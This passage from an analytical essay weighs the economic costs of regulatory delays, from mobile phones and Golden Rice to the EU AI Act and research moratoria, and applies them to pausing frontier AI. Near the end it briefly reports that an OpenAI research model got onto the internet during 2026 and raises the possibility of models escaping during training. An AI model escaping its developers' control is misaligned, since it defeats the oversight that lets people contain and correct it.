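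Gregory Rosston, an FCC economist, makes the best objection in a comment published with the paper. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so assuming a price 50 per cent higher may be much too low for the early years. Spread over three years, as Hausman spreads the cost of phones, $2,600 comes to $72 a month. Adding that to a bill 50 per cent above $49 gives about $145, almost exactly the price at which the straight-line estimate puts demand at zero. On that estimate, hardly anyone would have bought a mobile phone in 1983, and the delay would have cost very little. An earlier start might have brought prices down sooner, but computer chips were improving for many other reasons.

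Rosston also notes that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given each city a single provider, whereas after the delay each had two competing ones. For voice messaging, he suggests that the commission may have withheld permission in order to make AT&T open its network to rivals. Hausman replies that, if so, the FCC was using consumers to gain leverage over AT&T. He estimates that the subsidies the FCC feared would have done less than $100,000 of harm, against a gain of more than $1 billion.

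Another commentator, the economist Ariel Pakes, distrusted much of the statistical work but found the lower estimates convincing. He thought the keenest business customer would almost certainly pay $100 a month for a mobile phone. Pakes added that companies that expect long delays may never develop some products, a cost the method misses.

The FCC no longer spends years comparing rival applicants. It began using lotteries for some licences in the 1980s and auctions for spectrum in 1994, though its power to hold auctions lapsed in March 2023 and Congress restored it only in July 2025. Lighter rules also helped at the state level. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* finds that when Indiana moved away from its traditional control of telephone companies' profits, the companies created new services three times as fast and approval delays nearly disappeared.

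### Using the method on an AI model

Suppose 50 million people would pay $20 a month for a new AI model, a total of $12 billion a year. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, Hausman's straight-line formula gives a consumer surplus of $6 billion a year, so a six-month delay would cost users $3 billion.

But people would still have the previous model during the delay. If it were nearly as good, many customers would switch back to it if the new one's price rose slightly, so demand for the new one would be much more elastic. With an elasticity of 5, the surplus is only $1.2 billion a year and a six-month delay costs $600 million. In Hausman's cases, voice messaging competed with answering machines and had an elasticity of 1.61, while mobile phones had few substitutes and an elasticity of 0.51. One more version of an existing model is more like voice messaging, while a model that could do something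 entirely new, such as run a laboratory by itself, would be more like mobile phones.

The method has two drawbacks for anyone deciding whether to delay a model. It needs sales figures, which don't exist until the product is on sale. Pakes suggests estimating what people will pay for a product's features instead. That could work in advance for AI if a new model is mainly faster or more accurate than the last, but it would work badly for an ability no earlier model had. The method also counts only what buyers gain. If a chemist uses a $20 subscription to find a new antibiotic, nearly all the benefit goes to patients who never paid for the model.

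### Golden Rice and gene-edited crops

Some of the people with the most to gain from a new technology can pay almost nothing for it, so Hausman's method would barely count their gains. Golden Rice is the best-known example. Scientists added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries, especially where families eat little besides rice.

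Most countries require field trials and safety tests before they approve a genetically modified crop. Each approval covers one "event", meaning one particular insertion of the new genes into the plant. If that insertion turns out badly, the developers have to repeat much of the testing with another.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimate that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. Using option value in reverse, they calculate that the feared harm must have been at least $199 million a year to justify waiting this long. They take that figure as a measure of the political weight of the crop's opponents.

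The estimate treats the rice as available from about 2000, but it wasn't ready for farmers then. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that researchers spent years developing another, announced in 2005, that contained up to 23 times as much. Breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow. In trials in the Philippines, the leading candidate yielded less than ordinary rice, and the International Rice Research Institute had to switch to a version with the genes inserted at a different place in the genome. Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding Grain*, argue that such problems delayed the rice more than activists did.

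The two explanations overlap. Opponents destroyed a trial field in 2013, and because regulators approve one event at a time, developers had to commit early to a candidate that later failed. Wesseler and Zilberman's figure of 1.4 million years of life lost over ten years works out at about 140,000 for each year of delay. If the rules caused three of the ten years of delay and technical problems caused the rest, the rules account for about 420,000 of the years of life lost. That would still be a terrible loss, and nobody has established the right split.

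In 2021, after an approval process that took most of two decades, the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for cultivation. A Philippine appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024 because it wasn't satisfied that the rice was safe.

Europe's rules on gene-edited plants are a simpler case because the law itself was the main obstacle. Gene editing can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding DNA from another species. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that such plants fall under the strict 2001 law on genetically modified organisms. Older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations remained exempt, so a breeder could sell wheat with thousands of unknown mutations more easily than wheat with a single known change.

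In December 2025 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to treat plants with a limited number of gene edits much like ordinary ones. The plan includes a transition of about two years, so breeders in 2026 still work under the old law. AI laws can make the same mistake if they define dangerous models by how developers made them. Some already use the amount of computation in training as the test, which is easy to measure, but a small model trained for cyberattacks can be more dangerous than a large one.

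### How far the rules were to blame

The cases differ most in how clear it is that the rules caused the loss. The evidence is strongest where a working product was waiting for permission, or where regulators changed the rules for some products but not others.

| Case | Estimated loss | Evidence on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules demonstrably caused a loss** | | |
| Mobile phones, United States | $17 billion to $50 billion in 1983 (Hausman) | Other countries had the service first; the loss may be far smaller because early handsets were so expensive |
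| Voice messaging, United States | $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 1988 (Hausman) | The companies had asked for permission in 1981 and began soon after the ban ended |
| Reactor closures, Germany | €3 billion to €8 billion a year (Jarvis and colleagues) | The government closed plants that worked |
| Established medical devices, United States | About $53 million a year for each device type (Rogers) | Patents and competition rose where the FDA relaxed its rules; the effect on safety is disputed |
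| **Rules were one cause among several** | | |
| New reactors, United States | No reliable total | Safety checks on site caused about 30% of the cost increase for one building; poor productivity also mattered |
| New drugs after 1962, United States | $250 million to $350 million a year (Peltzman) | The decline may have begun earlier, and the method may miss much of the benefit |
| Golden Rice, India | 1.4 million years of life over a decade (Wesseler and Zilberman) | The early versions contained too little beta-carotene or gave poor harvests |

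## Do regulators usually err towards excess?

Housing, reactors, medicines and mobile phones are famous examples of costly regulation because critics have spent decades writing about them. These cases are evidence that a rule can cost far more than it is worth, but they don't establish how often that happens, because people chose them for how they turned out.

Selected examples of regulatory failure don't help a reader guess whether the next rule, perhaps on frontier AI, is likely to go too far. If a country has 1,000 safety rules, a critic can fill a book with the ten worst whether 50 of the rules are badly excessive or 500 are. Someone who wants stricter rules can write a similar book about ten disasters that nobody prevented.

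### What a fair sample would need

To get a fair sample, researchers need to draw at random from a list of risks rather than a list of rules, because a list of rules leaves out the dangers that governments ignored. They also need to decide what counts as excessive before they see the results.

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, completed the first part. They collected 11,992 descriptions of risks from 252 sources, merged the duplicates, removed those they couldn't use, and drew 100 at random from the 2,878 that remained. They then scored how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004. Building the list alone took a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year.

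The random sample gave a different result from the smaller set of cases used by the political scientist David Vogel, who concluded that Europe had become stricter than the United States since about 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, reply that only 5 per cent of the sample followed that pattern. For about a third of the risks, Europe and the United States had been equally cautious all along. Wiener and colleagues think Vogel's story appealed to some readers because it matched what they already believed.

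But the sample only shows which side of the Atlantic was stricter, and both could have been too strict or too lax. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of risks and assessed whether the rules on them were worth their cost.

### Four false alarms out of 88

The closest thing to a count of cases of over-regulation comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume described only dangers that governments had acted on too late. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

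For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and checked each against the scientific literature. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Their list of cases gives these totals:

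| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

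Two of the four false alarms did not involve restricting a technology. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 it had farmers plant extra maize because it feared a crop disease would be as destructive as it had been the year before. The other two look more like a limit on AI. From 1977 saccharin had to carry a warning label because it caused cancer in rats, through a mechanism that seems not to matter in people. For well over a decade, American regulators stopped approving new uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria.

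Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and that such mistakes are rare compared with missed harms. Their count doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because a rule against a real risk can still cost far more than the harm it prevents. For example, they classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most American forests were not known to have suffered. The damage to those forests doesn't show how much money was worth spending to prevent it.

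Their argument about nuclear power has a similar problem. They argue that critics of the American halt in reactor building overlooked other drawbacks, including the high cost of nuclear electricity. But safety rules caused part of that cost, and that part can't be used to defend the rules.

The count also treats every doubtful case as if the regulator had been right. If all 32 disputed risks turned out to be harmless, the share of false alarms would rise from 5 to 41 per cent. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" on weak grounds, such as the lack of a known safe dose or worst-case assumptions that regulators had made out of caution. Cox argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by such criteria. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but stand by the main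 result.

Most of the 88 cases came from four works, so the study in effect tests those writers' examples. Many of the examples did not hold up, which is a good reason to distrust lists of regulatory blunders, but the study doesn't measure how often rules in general are excessive.

### Harms that governments acted on late

The best-known missed harms took decades to deal with.

| Harm | Early warning | Main restrictions | Scale |
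|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1924: workers making the additive died of lead poisoning | United States: cuts from the 1970s, ban for road vehicles in 1996. Last country: 2021 | The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents over 1.2 million early deaths a year |
| Asbestos | 1898: a British factory inspector reported that the dust was harmful | Britain: dust controls in 1931, full ban in 1999 | More than 5,000 deaths a year in Great Britain |
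| Ozone-depleting gases | 1974: chemists predicted damage to the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Action from 1987 avoided about 20 million skin cancers |
| Risky finance before 2008 | 1998: a US regulator asked whether privately traded derivatives needed new rules | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Congress's auditors reported that lost US output could exceed $10 trillion |

The ozone figure is a United Nations estimate cited by CHE (2013), an American environmental health network, which also reports 130 million avoided cases of cataracts. This is the most encouraging of the four cases, because governments agreed on limits 13 years after the warning and prevented most of the damage. It is also one of Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms.

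Finance is the least clear case. Banks were already among the most heavily regulated companies, and the 2008 financial crisis had several causes, including careless mortgage lending. Rules on derivatives might have made the crisis smaller without preventing it.

Like housing and nuclear power, these cases are not a random sample, but they show why the size of regulators' mistakes matters as well as the number. A loss of $10 trillion is about a hundred times Hausman's estimate of what Americans lost because mobile phones arrived late, so one missed harm of that size could outweigh many false alarms.

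The two groups of cases also differ in what happened when officials did nothing. Blocks of flats, new reactors, drugs, mobile phone services and modified crops needed approval, so inaction blocked them. Companies could sell leaded petrol, asbestos, ozone-depleting gases and derivatives until a government stopped them, and the harm continued in the meantime.

Officials who have to justify a ban also have reasons not to impose one. Hansen and Tickner point out that once an agency admits there is a problem, the public expects it to act and the industry may accuse it of creating hysteria. Court challenges and slow procedures delay action further, especially in the United States. The argument that fear of blame makes regulators too strict therefore applies much better to officials who grant permission than to those who must write a new rule.

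If this pattern holds beyond a few famous cases, the mistake regulators are likely to make with AI depends on the kind of law. Where developers can release a model unless a government intervenes, regulators will probably act too late. If models needed approval before release, regulators would be more likely to hold back some that were safe enough.

### Why rules often cost less than predicted

American agencies have to estimate the cost of a major rule before issuing it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared agencies' forecasts with later studies of actual costs for 25 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Agencies overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated that of 6.

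They left out forecasts by industry, which has a reason to exaggerate costs. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in the 1990s, some industry estimates of the cost reached $1,500 a ton. By early 1999, a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150.

The cost forecasts are high partly because firms find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. Agencies may also soften a rule after consulting the public but leave the forecast unchanged. Some laws encourage agencies to estimate the highest likely cost instead of the average. Companies also have little reason to correct a forecast that is too high, though they are quick to complain about one that is too low.

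Some rules also cost less than forecast because they achieve less. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each on filters, but half ignore the rule. The total cost is $10 million instead of $20 million, and the rule removes only half as much pollution. Harrington and colleagues found that the two main American agencies overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it. Only rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, consistently cost less per unit than forecast.

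Ten surveys of comparisons like these each found that most forecasts were too high, but even that doesn't prove that agencies are biased. Suppose a type of rule costs $80 million four times out of five and $180 million the fifth time. The average is $100 million, so an agency that honestly forecasts the average will overestimate the cost four times out of five.

An agency can write a rule in ways that reduce its cost. Legal Planet (2022), a law blog, recommends letting firms choose how to comply, a lesson American regulators drew when they reviewed their limits on mercury from power plants. It also suggests an escape clause in case costs are much higher than expected.

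For AI, forecasts of direct compliance costs may well be too high. OpenAI's engineers, for example, will probably find ways to run its new monitoring with less computing power. But companies have less room to reduce the losses from a delay. If a rule makes a company wait nine months before it uses a model for research, better engineering can't shorten the wait.

### The cost to innovation

Agencies' forecasts usually include equipment and running costs but leave out discouraged investment and slower innovation. Harrington and colleagues did not measure these either, so a rule's measured cost can be lower than predicted even when its full cost, including lost inventions, is much higher. Two studies of European rules have tried to estimate the loss of innovation.

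In France, many labour regulations apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. A firm with 49 employees that invents something useful may have to hire more people to sell it, and then comply with all those rules. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate than the general pattern would predict. Firms normally innovate more when demand for their products rises, but the increase was much smaller among firms just below 50 employees.

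Aghion and colleagues use a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules reduce French innovation by about 5.4 per cent, a loss equivalent to 2.2 per cent of consumption. About four-fifths of that loss comes from individual firms innovating less, and the rest comes from there being fewer firms and from small firms doing more of the work.

The rules discourage only small improvements. An invention that would take a firm from 49 employees to 52 may not be worth the extra regulation, but one that would take it to 500 almost certainly is. VoxEU's *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*, a summary of the research, concludes that the usual estimates of regulation's cost are too low because they leave out the effect on innovation.

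The 2.2 per cent figure doesn't include what workers gain from the protections, so it doesn't show that France would be better off without them. It also comes from labour law, whose effects may differ from those of safety rules. The closest parallel in AI is a law that applies above a threshold of training computation. A developer just below the threshold might choose not to train a slightly larger model, while a company building a far more powerful one would go ahead.

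The other study concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The law requires app developers to ask users' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let users see, correct and delete the data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

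Most apps that disappear are no great loss, but nobody can tell in advance which new ones will become popular. If one new app in 1,000 becomes a hit and the number of new apps falls from 100,000 to 50,000, users lose 50 hits. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR reduces consumer surplus from apps by about a third in the long run.

That estimate is probably too high. Google was also removing apps that broke its own rules in those years, and without a comparison group of apps that the law didn't affect, the study can't cleanly separate the two causes. It also doesn't put a value on privacy, although NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that apps became less intrusive.

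The GDPR applied to a huge number of small developers, many of whom earned too little to make compliance worthwhile. A limit on frontier training would affect only a handful of very large companies. The app study is therefore a better warning about regulating the thousands of firms that build products on AI models than about pacing frontier training.

### Europe postpones part of its AI Act

The European Union has already eased its AI law. The AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay and simplify some of the Act's requirements. The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, describing them in its press release *AI Act* (2026) as support for companies that keeps the law's main provisions. National governments gave their final approval at the end of that month,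 according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply instead of August 2026, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028 instead of August 2027. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) cites an estimate that compliance costs €29,300 a year per system. At that rate, the 16-month delay saves the owner of a stand-alone system about €39,000.

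The Commission expected its whole package of digital reforms, which also covers data and cybersecurity rules, to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Spread over three years, that is about 0.01 per cent of the EU's output a year. The forecast does not include any gain from faster innovation.

ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview from a European research project, notes that the changes ease the duties of smaller organisations but also extend the limits on harmful uses, including fake intimate images made without consent.

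*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the EU's wider effort to cut digital regulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes to the Act are mostly cosmetic, because they gain time without fixing the overregulation.

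The delay is evidence that European politicians became more worried about the cost of the law. It doesn't show what the high-risk rules cost in practice, because the EU postponed them before they took effect. Those rules also cover particular uses of AI, so the delay provides very little evidence about limits on frontier training.

### What "judged excessive" means

When people say a rule was "judged excessive", they may mean that a study found its costs exceeded its benefits, that a government repealed it, or that opinion turned against it. Jarvis and colleagues' study of Germany's reactor closures is evidence of the first kind, which is the strongest, although the result depends on how the researchers value deaths and accidents.

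Repeal is weaker evidence, because governments can remove a rule for bad reasons or refuse a good one. In 2000 the US Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation, and eight years later they helped to spread the financial crisis. A change of opinion is weaker evidence still. Many people came to oppose housing restrictions partly because of Hsieh and Moretti's estimate, which later proved unreliable, though there are other good reasons to think the restrictions are harmful. The postponement of the AI Act reflects a change of opinion and a partial change in the law, but not a measurement of what the rules cost.

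None of this evidence gives a base rate for frontier AI. Hansen and Tickner's figure of 5 per cent, or 41 per cent if every disputed risk proves harmless, covers only cases that critics had already picked out. Harrington and colleagues measured the accuracy of forecasts, and a rule can cost less than forecast and still be excessive. Even a reliable average for all safety rules would combine rules on things as different as saccharin labels and nuclear reactors, and frontier AI may resemble neither.

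A base rate also wouldn't settle whether regulators are too strict. In the earlier example of a $99 billion missed harm and a $33 billion false alarm, a regulator could restrict three safe models for every dangerous one and still break even. If the costs were reversed, it would have to be right three times out of four to break even.

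## Do temporary limits end?

A limit meant to last a year has a much higher expected cost if there is a small chance that it stays in place for decades. Suppose each year of delay costs $500 billion, and a one-year limit has a 10 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. On average it lasts 2.9 years and costs $1.45 trillion, and more than two-thirds of that cost comes from the 20-year case. Governments and scientists have restricted several technologies while they waited to learn more. One limit ended after seven months, and another has lasted for more than fifty years.

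### Fifty years without supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. After test flights in the 1960s and 1970s caused a public backlash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, except for authorised tests.

According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes replacing the ban, researchers in 1973 could not say how strong a sonic boom people would accept, and nobody could reliably control booms. The agency recognised even then that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. But the ban had no end date, and it limited speed instead of noise, so even a silent supersonic aircraft would have broken it.

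The FAA spent decades on airport noise limits for supersonic aircraft, though these would not have lifted the ban on supersonic flight over land. It proposed limits in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994 to do more research. It proposed new ones in 2020, then turned to an international standard, which a United Nations aviation committee endorsed only in February 2025.

That same month Boom Supersonic, an American company, flew faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, using a technique in which the atmosphere bends the shock waves back upwards. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to take steps to repeal the ban within 180 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The agency didn't announce a proposal until 30 June 2026, almost seven months after that deadline. The proposal would let airlines fly supersonically if the pressure from the boom stayed below 0.11 pounds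 per square foot at the surface, where people would hear at most a low rumble.

The public had until 17 August to comment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, and the FAA still has to set limits for take-off and landing. The president's order gives it until June 2027 to finish the noise standards.

Nobody knows what the ban cost. Concorde, the only supersonic airliner that served the United States, was so expensive to run that it might have found few customers on American routes even without the ban. The FAA estimated only what its proposal would save in paperwork, about $2.4 million. But a company has little reason to design a quiet supersonic aircraft that it wouldn't be allowed to fly, so the lack of such aircraft doesn't show that the ban was harmless.

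### Research that stopped and restarted

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a type of bacteria found in the human gut might pick up genes that cause cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop some of these experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. Many scientists protested, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

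The conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work should resume. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the terms. Laboratories would match their precautions to the estimated danger and be strictest at first. A few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in December 1978, after experience suggested that the dangers were small.

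The National Library of Medicine judges that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly, although nobody seems to have measured the lost work. The scientists wanted to get back to their experiments, and some saw commercial uses for them. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, during the moratorium (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*), and Genentech was founded in 1976. The same ambitions also weakened the rules that replaced the moratorium, because researchers in San Francisco broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene.

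A later pause took longer to end. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The government would lift the pause only once it had a new system for reviewing such experiments (BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017)). Producing that system took more than three years, and the NIH lifted the pause the day it was announced, in December 2017.

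In May 2025 Trump again suspended funding for this kind of research until the government had "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy", as Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported. The order allowed 120 days to write that policy, and Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed the deadline. The policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026 and permanently banned federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. It also keeps the suspension in place until agencies have set up a review body and written guidance, for which they have another 180 days.

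Like the first pause, the second had a stated condition for ending, but that condition did not specify what the new policy would allow. In September 2026 Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that 40 projects were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Experts disagree about whether the country lost much. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said in 2017 that experiments with enhanced viruses had done almost nothing to prepare for a pandemic and might start one. But in 2026 even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the new policy might be too strict or too loose in practice.

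### What the stem-cell limits cost

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. Researchers first isolated human ones in 1998, and many Americans objected because obtaining them destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing groups of these cells, called lines, but not on new ones. States and private donors could still pay for work on new lines, but scientists who also had federal money had to do that work in a separate laboratory.

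Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how much research the United States lost. They separately counted the papers by American and foreign authors that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. Because the American share might have fallen anyway as other countries did more science, they made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that also emerged in the United States in 1998 and that the policy didn't affect.

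If American output, relative to the rest of the world, fell by 20 per cent in RNA interference and by 60 per cent in stem cells, it would stand at 80 per cent and 40 per cent of its old levels. Since 40 is half of 80, the estimated effect of the policy would be a 50 per cent loss.

The actual loss was about 51 per cent in 2001, 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. If the United States would otherwise have produced the same number of papers each year, it lost nearly three years' worth over the seven years.

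The recovery began before President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, and researchers who worked with foreign colleagues lost less than those who didn't. Furman and colleagues think the leading universities found other money, as Harvard did from private donors. State governments helped little at first, because none awarded research grants until December 2005.

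The study counts papers, which are only a rough guide to future treatments. It also compares the United States with other countries, so if some of the work moved abroad, the world lost less than the United States did. A binding limit on frontier training would probably allow less of a recovery, because a company couldn't escape it by finding another source of money.

### Why some limits ended sooner

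| Limit | Who imposed it | How long it lasted | What was supposed to end it | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Scientists, voluntarily | 7 months, 1974–1975 | A conference | A brief delay |
| Funding for some virus research | US government | 3 years, 2014–2017 | A new review system | 21 projects paused, 10 of them later exempted |
| Funding for some virus research, second pause | US president | Since May 2025 | A new policy | 40 projects on hold in September 2026 |
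| Funding for new stem-cell lines | US president | 7½ years, 2001–2009 | Nothing specified | Nearly three years' worth of American papers by 2007 |
| Supersonic flight over land | US regulator | Since 1973 | Nothing specified | Unknown |

None of these limits had an expiry date, so they can't show how well expiry dates work. A deadline for replacing a limit is much weaker than an expiry date, because the old limit stays in force if the government misses the deadline. This happened with both the supersonic rule and the virus policy.

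The two limits with no stated condition for ending lasted longest. A condition helps most when it names an event that somebody has to organise, as Berg and colleagues did with their conference. It helps less when officials can take as long as they like, or when meeting it can lead to a stricter rule, as happened with virus research.

Whether a limit ends also depends on why people wanted it. Biologists stopped their DNA experiments because they didn't know how dangerous the work was, and evidence could settle that. Opponents of stem-cell research thought it wrong to destroy embryos, and no experiment could have changed their minds. That limit ended because the country elected a different president. Some people who want to slow AI would resume development once models were shown to be safe, while others object to replacing human work at all. A limit that depends on support from both groups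 may be hard to lift even after the safety problems are solved.

A limit can also end sooner if people stand to gain from resuming the work. Biologists already had laboratories and half-finished experiments when they paused some recombinant DNA research in 1974. No American airline had supersonic aircraft when the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban discouraged anyone from building them. A long limit can therefore prevent the growth of an industry that would have campaigned to end it.

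Five cases are too few to separate these causes. The DNA moratorium was voluntary, had a clear condition for ending and affected people who were eager to resume, and any of the three could explain why it was so short.

### The AI slowdowns of 2026

The AI companies' own slowdowns fit the pattern. Neither of OpenAI's halts lasted more than two weeks, and Anthropic's delay is due to end in January. Each company decides when to resume and loses ground to rivals while it waits.

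The US government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models for less than three weeks. A compulsory limit can therefore end quickly too, at least when a rich company and its customers want it lifted. A halt to frontier training would face similar pressure, so a fifty-year freeze like the supersonic one is less likely.

The more immediate danger with a company's own pause is that it ends too soon. Less than three weeks after OpenAI's first halt ended, one of its research models got onto the internet and the company stopped training again.

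An international pause would be harder to lift, because several governments would have to agree that it was safe to resume. The FAA decided not to wait for an international standard for quieter supersonic flight because the United Nations aviation body doesn't expect to finish one until 2031. An AI treaty could face similar delays, although a government that lost patience could withdraw.

### When permission is hard to take back

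The opposite worry is that society might allow something it can't reverse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy. Legislators could later penalize people for using those copies but couldn't get them all deleted. In this respect a published model is harder to undo than a ban, which a legislature can repeal in a day.

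Dependence builds more slowly. Italian programmers could easily replace ChatGPT in 2023, but a hospital that has used AI for ten years may no longer employ staff who can do the work without it. Acemoglu and Lensman favour slow adoption because of the risk of getting stuck in this way.

Harmful products can also gain political support. Leaded petrol stayed on sale somewhere in the world for 97 years after it first killed workers, nearly twice as long as the supersonic ban has lasted so far. AI companies that grow rich from a dangerous product could similarly pay to defend it.

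These risks justify particular care about publishing the weights of the most capable models and about uses that would be hard to abandon. They are a weaker reason to stop a company from training a model that it keeps on its own computers, because the company can still decide not to release it. This assumes the model can't escape or do serious harm during training, which OpenAI's experience in 2026 makes less certain.

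### Rules designed to end

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the opening example, a clause that ended the limit within three years would cut its average length from 2.9 years to 1.2 and its expected cost from $1.45 trillion to $600 billion.

That calculation assumes that legislators will let the law lapse, and they may not. The US Congress allowed its 1994 ban on some semi-automatic weapons to expire on schedule in 2004. But it made most of the temporary surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act permanent within five years. A sunset clause can also end a useful power because legislators neglect to renew it. The Federal Communications Commission's power to auction radio spectrum lapsed this way for more than two years.

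Letting a limit on AI expire on a set date could be dangerous. Biologists' fears about recombinant DNA faded with experience, but AI models may be far more dangerous when a limit expires than when it began. Companies could also spend the pause buying chips and planning much larger training runs, then start them all on the day it ends.

A limit that rises in steps avoids that jump. A government might cap the computation in any training run and double the cap every year, so the largest runs could grow gradually. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is more cautious because its cap rises only while the evidence is good.

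Training computation becomes a worse guide to a model's danger as methods improve. If training gets three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 900 units of computation today will take only 100 in two years. A cap would have to fall to keep that ability out of reach but rise to keep applying only to the largest models as they grew, so a single cap couldn't serve both purposes for long.

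The FAA faced a similar problem with its speed limit and now proposes to regulate the sonic boom instead of the speed. It also plans to include regular reviews in its final noise standards so that they can keep up with quieter aircraft. An AI law could likewise base its limits on what a model can do in tests, such as breaking into a well-defended network. That would be fairer to developers of large but harmless models, but no current test measures what a model might do nearly as reliably as a microphone measures a boom.

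The Asilomar rules also rewarded safety work. Scientists could do some experiments in simpler laboratories once they had bacteria less likely to survive outside the lab. The National Library of Medicine describes one standard under which only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive. An AI law could work the same way by letting a company train a larger model once independent testers had failed to break its safeguards. The companies most eager to resume would then have the strongest reason to pay for safety research.

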